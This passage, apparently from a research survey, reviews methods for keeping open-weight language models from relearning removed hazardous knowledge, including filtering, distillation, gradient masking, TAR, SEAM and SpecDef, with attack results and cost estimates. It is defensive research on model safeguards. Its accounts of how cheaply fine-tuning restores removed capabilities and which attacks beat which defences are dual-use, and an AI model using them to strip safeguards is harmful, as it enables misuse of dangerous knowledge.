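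The factor of 7,000 doesn't apply to fine-tuning, which takes much less compute. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the placeholder model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU. The milder form of token filtering needed 3 times as many, and document filtering needed 1.5 times as many. Filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size, partly because RMU weakened quickly as models grew. With every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining.

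Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared similar methods on models with up to about a billion parameters and added one of their own. They removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the tokens, and pretrained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The table gives the number of tokens from PubMed, a database of medical papers, that each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model:

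| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

Token filtering has a much smaller lead over RMU here than in Rathi and Radford's experiments. One likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered.

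At the largest size, gradient ascent during pretraining made the model about 20 times as slow to recover as document filtering alone, with little effect on general text. The trend with size is only approximate, because the researchers changed some settings for the largest model. The advantage was also smaller on medical questions, where the two largest models did no worse than models with token filtering by the end of a longer round of fine-tuning. Although 2.09 million tokens is far more than 100,000, it is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text.

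### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, but developers can use distillation on a model that already exists. In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that this can avoid passing an unwanted capability to the student.

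Researchers tested whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned a capability has actually lost it. They pretrained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. But a randomly initialized network trained to copy the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The difference in learning speed therefore came from the weights the copying started from, since the final outputs were nearly the same.

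Of course, a developer who already had a perfectly filtered model would simply release it. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced it with an ordinary unlearned model:

1. They applied a standard unlearning method, such as gradient difference or RMU, to produce the teacher.
2. They gave a student of the same design random weights.
3. They ran both models on the same text and trained the student to minimise the difference between their predictions, D = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i), where p_i and q_i are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token i.

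Suppose unlearning has made the teacher unsure which of four Korean tokens comes next, so it gives each a probability of 25%. A student that does the same has D = 0, while one that gives the correct token 97% and the others 1% each has D = 2.1, so training pushes it towards the teacher's equal probabilities. The teacher's hidden layers may still encode a lot of knowledge of Korean, but the student learns only from the teacher's outputs.

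The researchers fine-tuned the models on the unwanted material for 500 steps at several learning rates and recorded the fastest recovery. The distilled students relearned Korean more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model never trained on Korean. The method also worked for removing multiplication and division, although less well with RMU. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of these problems, and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems it was supposed to keep solving. A teacher made with another unlearning method, which flattens the model's predictions on unwanted text, did better on both, scoring 1.3% and 80%.

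Distilling into random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues started the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_teacher + α · β · N

where N is a set of random weights, α controls the damage and β scales the noise. This is shrink-and-perturb again, followed by distillation to repair the damage. With α = 0.6, the student keeps 40% of each of the teacher's weights. A larger α made relearning slower but repair more expensive. At the strongest settings, the students resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

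That saving is relative to a second pretraining run, and the developer has already paid for the first. A developer who plans ahead would therefore spend less by filtering. But many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and unlearning the capability first would add little to their costs.

The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and set α to 0.25. The damaged and repaired model relearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity more slowly than a model that had only undergone unlearning. But it scored about 5% lower on MMLU, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they did too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original model was trained on. A developer with more computing power could test this.

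### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

A filter has to recognise the unwanted text, and a model can learn from whatever the filter misses. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to make such mistakes less harmful with a method called selective gradient masking. In each layer of the network, they reserved one attention head and 64 other units for the unwanted topic. They then trained on three groups of text:

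- On text labelled as unwanted, they updated only the reserved weights.
- On some of the text labelled as harmless, they switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them.
- On all other text, they trained the whole network normally.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

A two-weight model shows why the separate updates matter. Suppose it outputs (r + f)·x, where f is the reserved weight, and starts with r = 1 and f = 0. An unwanted example has x = 1 and a target of 3. Ordinary gradient descent changes both weights equally and ends at r = 2 and f = 1. Deleting f then leaves an output of 2, so half of the learned increase remains. If training changes only f, it ends at r = 1 and f = 2, and deleting f returns the output to 1.

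The method also limits what the model learns from unlabelled text. Once the reserved weights have begun to handle a topic, other text on that topic mainly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted language. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage was smaller in larger models, but they tested none above 64 million parameters.

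In a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They then fine-tuned it on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model:

| Method | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
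| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

Masking matched the stricter filter without discarding the articles on neighbouring subjects, but it slowed general learning by the equivalent of 5–6% of the computation. Some of its resistance to fine-tuning may come from this slowdown, because a less trained model has more to learn. Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with a filtered model that they had stopped training early, at the same level of general performance, and the two behaved alike in the later stages of fine-tuning.

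One training run produces two models, which is an advantage over filtering. A developer could give the complete model to vetted biosecurity researchers and publish the model without the reserved weights.

These models are far smaller than current language models, and the experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could do. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied the same general approach to models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning, while earlier work used at most 5 billion. Those experiments concern behaviours learned after pretraining, so they don't show whether the approach can confine knowledge from pretraining at that scale.

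### Why an absence is not permanent

A perfectly filtered model is the same as a never-trained control, so the missing capability is in grade 4. But the model has already learned almost everything else, so teaching it that capability can take little further training.

Rosati and colleagues measured how much general knowledge can help a very small language model learn to tell world news from business news. A network with random weights had not reached the required level after 1,000 steps. A pretrained model that had never learned the task needed about 75 steps. A third model, which had learned the task and then unlearned it, was slower, at about 252. The comparison is rough, because the second model was also much worse at recognising other kinds of news. But pretraining alone had reduced the number of steps needed by a factor of more than 13.

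In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on protein sequences but left out those of viruses. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored almost all the lost performance, using no more than about $80 of computing time even for the largest model.

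Larger models needed more training to recover the capability. This training also grew as a share of pretraining, at least for predicting missing parts of viral sequences, whereas Rathi and Radford found that the share fell in language models. It is therefore unclear whether filtering will offer relatively more or less protection as models grow.

The share also varies greatly between experiments. The Wikipedia model needed about 91 million tokens of biology to recover, or roughly two-thirds of the biology text that the unfiltered model had seen. That was about 2.5% of all its pretraining text, whereas Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed only 0.0005%. Their unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, so a filtered model may have caught up on PubMed papers partly by getting used to their style. A model that catches up after few tokens in such a test has not necessarily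 become good at medicine.

In *Deep Ignorance*, 305 million tokens is about 0.06% of pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning run of that length costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and they expect the text to be harder to obtain. Producing the WMDP questions and the accompanying collections of papers cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material may be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore offers the most protection when the removed knowledge is hard to find elsewhere. If it is in published papers, an attacker can collect them and train the model on them, or put the relevant paper in the prompt.

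## Making a model resist further training

A model that never learned a dangerous subject can often learn it with little training, so several research groups have tried to change how a model learns, not just what it has learned. They want to cause something like loss of plasticity deliberately, but with a narrower effect, because ordinary loss of plasticity impairs harmless learning as well as harmful learning. The protected model has to keep working after release, and ideally a company could still fine-tune it on customer service records.

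Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, credit the idea to Henderson and colleagues, who in 2023 looked for weights from which a model could easily learn harmless tasks but would get stuck on harmful ones. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, define a stricter goal. Let f be the original model and g the protected one, and let C(g → p) be the cost of the cheapest way to bring g to performance p on a new task. The protection has a locking factor κ, greater than 1, if for every task and every p

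C(g → p) ≥ κ · C(f → p)

while g stays almost as good as f at everything f could already do. The cost is in hours of computing time, and it includes any search for good training settings. If fine-tuning the original costs $50, a locking factor of 10 raises the price to $500.

Under this definition, the attacker knows how the protection works but has much less computing power than it takes to pretrain a comparable model, or to train a new network to imitate the protected one. No protection can stop someone with enough computing power to do either. A model meets the definition only if it takes more training to adapt it to any task, including harmless ones. Some methods slow all further training in this way, while others are meant to slow only harmful training.

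### Simulating the attack during safety training

TAR, the method that MUDMAN's developers used for comparison, trains a model against simulated attacks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, begin with a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning or refusal training. They then repeat three steps, 750 times in the case of hazardous knowledge:

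1. They fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful material for 64 steps.
2. They measure how well the safeguard survived in the copy, and compute the gradient that would make it survive better.
3. They apply that gradient to the original model, along with another that preserves its performance and internal activations on ordinary text.

Applying the copy's gradient to the original is an approximation. The exact gradient would have to account for all 64 steps of the simulated attack, which takes far more computation.

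The result depends on how Tamirisa and colleagues measure survival in step 2. When they trained the model to raise the copy's loss on harmful text, it learned to make the loss rise sharply during the first few steps of an attack, but the loss was low again by the later steps. Raising entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible next tokens, worked better. With that objective, the simulated attacker eventually made little progress at any point in the attack.

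They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject, by default 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, and on the unrelated parts of MMLU:

| Subject | WMDP, no defence | WMDP, RMU after attacks | WMDP, TAR before attacks | WMDP, TAR after attacks | MMLU, no defence | MMLU, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
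| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The attacks almost completely undid RMU but left the TAR models scoring close to chance. The TAR models also lost 10.6 points of general knowledge on average. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five kinds of tampering, jailbreaks succeeded an average of 64% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 73% against the ordinary chat model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

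An average over attacks can also hide a weakness. If 25 attacks left accuracy at 30% and one restored it to 70%, the average would still be below 32%, but an attacker needs only the one that works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against some attacks unlike those in its training, though they expect developers could fix these weaknesses.

Later tests were less favourable to TAR, which was one of nine protected Llama models whose recovery Rosati and colleagues timed. At the slowest learning rate, it had reached only 31% on hazardous biology after 510 steps. At the settings that gave the fastest recovery, it passed 60% in 66 steps. The other eight protected models recovered faster, and the ordinary model needed only 10 steps, so TAR did slow recovery, although 66 steps is still a trivial amount of training.

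Longer simulated attacks might produce stronger protection, but they require more computation per update. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, which records how far a many-step attack moves the weights and reuses that displacement for several updates. Reusing the displacement from a 64-step attack for eight updates reduces the simulation to an average of eight steps per update. On three benchmarks, PATCHER cut the attack success rate by 53% to 68% compared with the second-best method.

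### Tying harmful learning to general damage

SEAM, the method of Wang and colleagues, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let g_harm be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_safe the gradient on harmless ones. A small step of size η that reduces the harmful loss changes the harmless loss by approximately

−η · ‖g_harm‖ · ‖g_safe‖ · cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and η is 0.1. If cos φ is 0.5, a harmful step also lowers the harmless loss by 0.05. If cos φ is −0.5, the same step raises it by 0.05, so each bit of harmful learning makes the model worse at everything else.

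SEAM trains the model to make this cosine as negative as possible. It also trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and uses gradient ascent on harmful answers so that an attack needs more steps and does more damage to the model. This training lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four general tests only from 51.6% to 50.8%. The protected model could still learn harmless tasks. After fine-tuning, it scored 94.4% on a sentiment test, against 94.0% for the original, and 17.3% on school maths, against 18.8%.

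In one experiment, the researchers built the protection from seven categories of harmful request and then fine-tuned the model on other categories:

| Learning rate | Ordinary model: harmfulness | Ordinary model: general ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 27.1 | 51.9% | 11.7 | 49.7% |
| 0.00005 | 78.5 | 50.2% | 1.5 | 47.7% |
| 0.00008 | 79.2 | 49.1% | 0.0 | 37.3% |
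| 0.0002 | 77.5 | 48.9% | 0.0 | 26.6% |

The protection worked well at the higher learning rates, where the model either stayed harmless or stopped being useful. The gentlest attack, shown in the first row, was a partial exception. Its result narrowly meets the definition of a compromised model that Wang and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, which is harmfulness above 10 and general ability above 30%.

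They also found that a collapsed model is extremely hard to repair. This matters little to an attacker, who can return to the downloaded weights and try different settings. The researchers tested several attacks adapted to SEAM. They left for future work any attacks designed to learn a specific harmful task while preserving the model's other capabilities.

### Raising the curvature

A third approach makes training unstable unless the steps are tiny. Take the loss ½Lw², where w is a single weight and L is the curvature. The gradient is Lw, so a step of gradient descent gives

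w ← w − ηLw = (1 − ηL)w

The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if 1 − ηL lies between −1 and 1, so the learning rate η must be below 2/L. Raising L a thousandfold therefore makes the largest usable learning rate a thousand times smaller.

This also slows progress in every flatter direction. Growing weights can accidentally cause the same slowdown in continual learning. If a harmful skill lies in a direction with a curvature of 1, raising L from 10 to 10,000 increases the number of steps needed to halve its error from about three to about 3,500. With L at 10,000, a trainer who ignores the limit and uses a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies any error in w by about 1,000 at every step, which soon destroys the model.

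Rounding is a further obstacle because computers store weights with limited precision. In one common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. Rosati and colleagues note that many language models fail to learn with learning rates below about 0.000001. If the curvature is high enough, any step large enough to have an effect also makes training diverge.

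Better optimisers can reduce the delay. For the best method that uses only gradients, the worst-case number of steps grows with the square root of L, so a thousandfold increase in curvature multiplies that number by about 32.

High-curvature weights are surprisingly hard to find by training. Sakamoto and colleagues trained a small handwritten-digit classifier to keep its outputs the same while increasing the curvature or moving the weights far from where they started. They tried 29 strengths for this second goal and three learning rates. None of the runs achieved both goals, although suitable weights exist. The defender is using gradient descent to look for weights where gradient descent works badly, and this makes the search itself difficult.

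SpecDef, which Rosati and colleagues introduced in February 2026, avoids the search by calculating the change directly. It edits a few layers once, before release, so that the model gives the same outputs but its loss has much sharper curvature. Editing ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds. A multiplier sets the strength of the edit. With multipliers of up to a billion, scores on four general tests changed by no more than one percentage point.

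The researchers applied SpecDef to an unlearned Llama model and tried to restore its knowledge of hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, accuracy passed 60% in 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run diverged almost immediately at all five learning rates, and accuracy ended near 20%. Three curvature-aware optimisers also failed to overcome the defence once the multiplier was large enough.

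A multiplier that is too small can be worse than none, because steeper curvature also means larger gradients, which speed up learning as long as training remains stable. In a test of harmful fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate, the original model took 293 steps to pass a harmfulness score of 60%. With a multiplier of 1,000, the runs ended after 33 steps on average, with a score of 67%, although at least one of the three had diverged by then. Only a multiplier of a million made every run diverge.

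SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, because the steep directions affect any training data. *Deep Ignorance* shows the opposite case, a model that is easy to adapt but lacks certain knowledge. BECON, a newer method that also concerns curvature, is less drastic than SpecDef but gives weaker protection. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that BECON slowed harmful fine-tuning without preventing it, and that stronger resistance reduced overall performance. Under the strongest attacks, models defended with TAR and with RepNoise, a method that turns a model's representations of harmful text into noise, reached similar levels of harmfulness. The paper interprets this as a shared limit of current defences.

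### Making all fine-tuning more expensive

Training a model uses more memory than running it, and Sakamoto and colleagues exploit this difference with a method called DLR-Lock. A model that is only answering questions can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it, but during training the computer has to keep these outputs to calculate the gradients. DLR-Lock replaces each feed-forward block of a transformer with a long chain of narrow layers that computes nearly the same function.

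For example, a block might have 9.4 million weights in a model that represents each token by 1,024 numbers. A narrow layer that reduces those numbers to 64 and then expands them back to 1,024 has 2 × 1,024 × 64 weights, or about 131,000. The block's 9.4 million weights are therefore enough for a chain of 72 such layers. If training has to store at least 1,024 numbers per token for each layer, the chain needs about 74,000 per token. Sakamoto and colleagues prove that when these stored values take up most of the memory, the resources needed for ordinary fine-tuning rise at least in proportion to the ratio of the two widths, which is 16 here. They assume that the locked model needs as many training tokens as the original.

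Sakamoto and colleagues trained each chain to reproduce the outputs of the block it replaces, then trained the whole model to match the original's predictions. The locked models kept most of their quality, and the remaining gap shrank with more of this training. The long chains also made standard fine-tuning recipes unstable. The researchers tried several attacks that used full knowledge of the method, and none made fine-tuning efficient again. Harmless users also need the extra resources to fine-tune the model, although they can still run and inspect it.

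Developers can also build in resistance during pretraining. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) choose 70% of the weights early in pretraining, train only those from then on, and keep the choice secret. Someone who later fine-tunes the released model will also change the other 30%, which never adapted to the data, and this tends to disrupt what the trained weights have learned. A trusted partner who knows which weights to train can adapt the model more successfully.

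The method limits fine-tuning but falls well short of preventing it. In a model with 1.1 billion parameters, full fine-tuning raised accuracy on a sentiment test from 51% to 76% with the method and from 51% to 83% without it. On a test of whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy after fine-tuning was 64% with the method and 79% without it. Before fine-tuning, both versions scored close to chance on these two tests. They had little capability to lose, so these results give little support to the researchers' conclusion that the method preserves the model's original capabilities.

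A selective alternative depends on a component that the attacker can't change. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module after the last transformer layer. The module lets the model's outputs through almost unchanged, but when the internal state resembles known harmful examples, it reduces the gradient passed back to the earlier layers to nearly zero. This blocks learning the way a dead unit does, but only for some inputs, and the model keeps working.

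Across six combinations of model and dataset, harmful fine-tuning left the attack success rate close to its level before release. On one dataset, blocking harmful examples more strongly also blocked more safe ones. Huang and colleagues exclude attacks that remove, replace or bypass the module, and consider attackers with about 100 harmful examples. These assumptions suit an online fine-tuning service better than a model that anyone can download and edit.

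### A limit on slowing training

Many of these defences have failed adaptive tests, in which the tester knows how a defence works and chooses the attack accordingly. Developers often report that a model resists fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But the best resistance Casper and colleagues could find in tests by outside researchers was several hundred fine-tuning steps. They add that models that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

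In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues proved that part of this weakness is fundamental. Their proof applies to a broad class of methods, including SpecDef, that protect a model by slowing the convergence of training. An adversary who knows enough about the method can restore fast training with overhead that grows linearly with the size of the model. The proof assumes inputs of limited size and standard network components, conditions that most current models meet.

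The defender can increase the resources an adversary needs, but only slowly. In a test on a 360-million-parameter model, increasing SpecDef's multiplier from 100,000 to 10 million raised the adversary's overhead in model size from about 4 times to 10 times. With the larger multiplier, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, and memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes. That might discourage a hobbyist, but not a well-funded group. The theorem concerns how many steps training needs, so it doesn't directly cover DLR-Lock, which mainly increases the resources each step needs.

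### Zero information does not guarantee slow recovery

If slowing the training offers limited security, an alternative is to remove every trace of the capability. Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal requires zero mutual information between a fact and the weights. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues showed that meeting this requirement at release does not guarantee slow recovery.

The mutual information between a correct answer Y and something observable in the model, Z, is

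I(Y; Z) = Σ p(y, z) log₂ [p(y, z) / (p(y) p(z))]

where the sum runs over all combinations of y and z. Suppose Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If Z always equals Y, each of the two combinations that occur has a probability of ½, while p(y)p(z) is ¼. The ratio is 2, its logarithm is 1, and the total is 1 bit. If Z is always 0, the ratio is 1 and the mutual information is zero. Nobody can then do better than guess Y from Z, however sophisticated their method. This is a much stronger condition than a low test score.

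But it describes only the model as released. How quickly the model learns depends on how its outputs would change if its weights changed, and two models with identical outputs can differ completely in how their outputs would change. In the earlier two-weight example, the output is zero at both weight settings, yet gradient descent restores the task in one step from one setting and never from the other.

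A guarantee based on mutual information alone has to hold for every model with the same value, including the one that recovers fastest. A model whose output contains no information about a task can recover the task in one training step, so zero mutual information cannot guarantee that recovery will take more than one step.

The last layer of a large model can behave similarly. Suppose it multiplies features from earlier layers by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant. Setting W to zero makes the output the same for every input, so the output contains no information about any task. But the slope of the output with respect to each weight in W is the feature that weight multiplies, and zeroing W doesn't change the features. If they can separate right answers from wrong ones well enough, the layer can relearn the task quickly.

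The same reasoning applies to filtering. Leaving documents out of training can reduce the mutual information between those documents and the weights to zero, but this doesn't determine how fast the model would learn from them later. The re-test of *Deep Ignorance* illustrates this on a large model, where rewriting the weights changed the speed of relearning.

Conversely, weights can keep all the information about an example while the model's behaviour hardly shows it. Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and, with a learning rate of 0.1, takes one step towards a label of 1 or −1, then 50 steps towards 0. It ends at about 0.0005 or −0.0005, so the model's output is almost zero, but the sign still reveals the label. Those 50 steps barely delay relearning, which takes only about one step more at the same rate than it would have taken before them.

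### The same behaviour, relearned in 25 steps

Rosati and colleagues tested their argument on BERT-Tiny, the very small language model that had learned to distinguish world news from business news. Unlearning reduced its accuracy on this task from 92% to about 53%, close to guessing, while preserving its performance on other news. They then rewrote the weights of one unlearned copy without changing its outputs or internal representations. This reduced the number of steps the copy needed to recover from 280 to 25, with the same batches of data and the same choice of learning rates.

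No behavioural test could have predicted the difference, because the two versions behave identically. A test of their internal representations would not have predicted it either. The information that a simple classifier could extract from the last layer had fallen from 0.46 to 0.12 nats (a perfect answer to a two-way question is worth 0.69), which is slightly less than it could extract from a network with random weights.

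The experiment also makes recovery time harder to use as evidence of removal. The never-trained control needed 75 steps, while the unlearned copy needed 280 in its original form and 25 after the rewriting, which gives recovery ratios of 3.7 and 0.33. The first ratio seems to indicate thorough removal, and the second that much of the skill was left. A fairer comparison would also look for the fastest version of the control, which might need far fewer than 75 steps. These results come from a single run on a tiny model, so the size of the drop may not be typical, but they are enough to show that a slow recovery in one form of a model does not guarantee a slow recovery in another.

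### What a guarantee would have to bound

A real guarantee would have to limit how much progress an attacker can make during training. Suppose no permitted step can reduce the loss on a harmful task by more than Δ. Bringing the loss from L₀ down to ε then takes at least

(L₀ − ε) / Δ

steps. If the loss starts at 2.0, the attacker needs 0.5, and Δ is 0.001, that is at least 1,500 steps.

The difficulty is proving that Δ is small. The bound has to hold at every point the attacker can reach, because learning changes the network's features and so its ability to learn more. It also has to cover every optimiser and learning rate available to the attacker, and every way of rewriting the weights before training that takes little compute. Rosati and colleagues suggest that limits on step size and on how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights could be part of such a proof, but measuring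 these only at release would not be enough. A guarantee also needs a number of steps below which recovery is impossible, and their analysis of learning speed gives only a number that is sufficient for recovery.

Requiring a minimum number of training steps doesn't guarantee that retraining will be slow or expensive, because 1,500 steps may take only minutes. It also doesn't cover what the model will do when someone puts the missing knowledge in its prompt. Rosati and colleagues suggest traditional security methods, such as encryption and hardware that verifies what it is running. Neither is ready for ordinary open-weight releases. Casper and colleagues report that current systems for computing on encrypted data can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and that tying a model to secure hardware would require specialised equipment.

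### Where slower training still helps

Many people who weaken a model's safeguards don't intend to. A company that fine-tunes a chat model on its own records isn't looking for the most effective attack, so a defence may preserve the model's safeguards even if a determined expert could defeat it. Rosati and colleagues similarly distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the protection, from security, where somebody is. They add that resistance to training could help when a model learns unsafe behaviour because training happens to reward it.

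SEAM gives the clearest evidence of this benefit. Fine-tuning on a dataset in which one in five examples was harmful raised the ordinary Llama-2 model's harmfulness score from 5 to 77. The protected model's score rose from 4 to 9.5, and its general ability stayed at about 51%. A company that failed to notice the harmful examples would therefore have ended up with a much safer model if it had started from the protected one.

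SpecDef is less suitable for such a company, because it would also stop the harmless training. It fits a model that its developer expects people to use as released. Even then, users who try to fine-tune the model need a clear warning, or they may mistake the protection for a bug in their own code and spend days trying to fix it.
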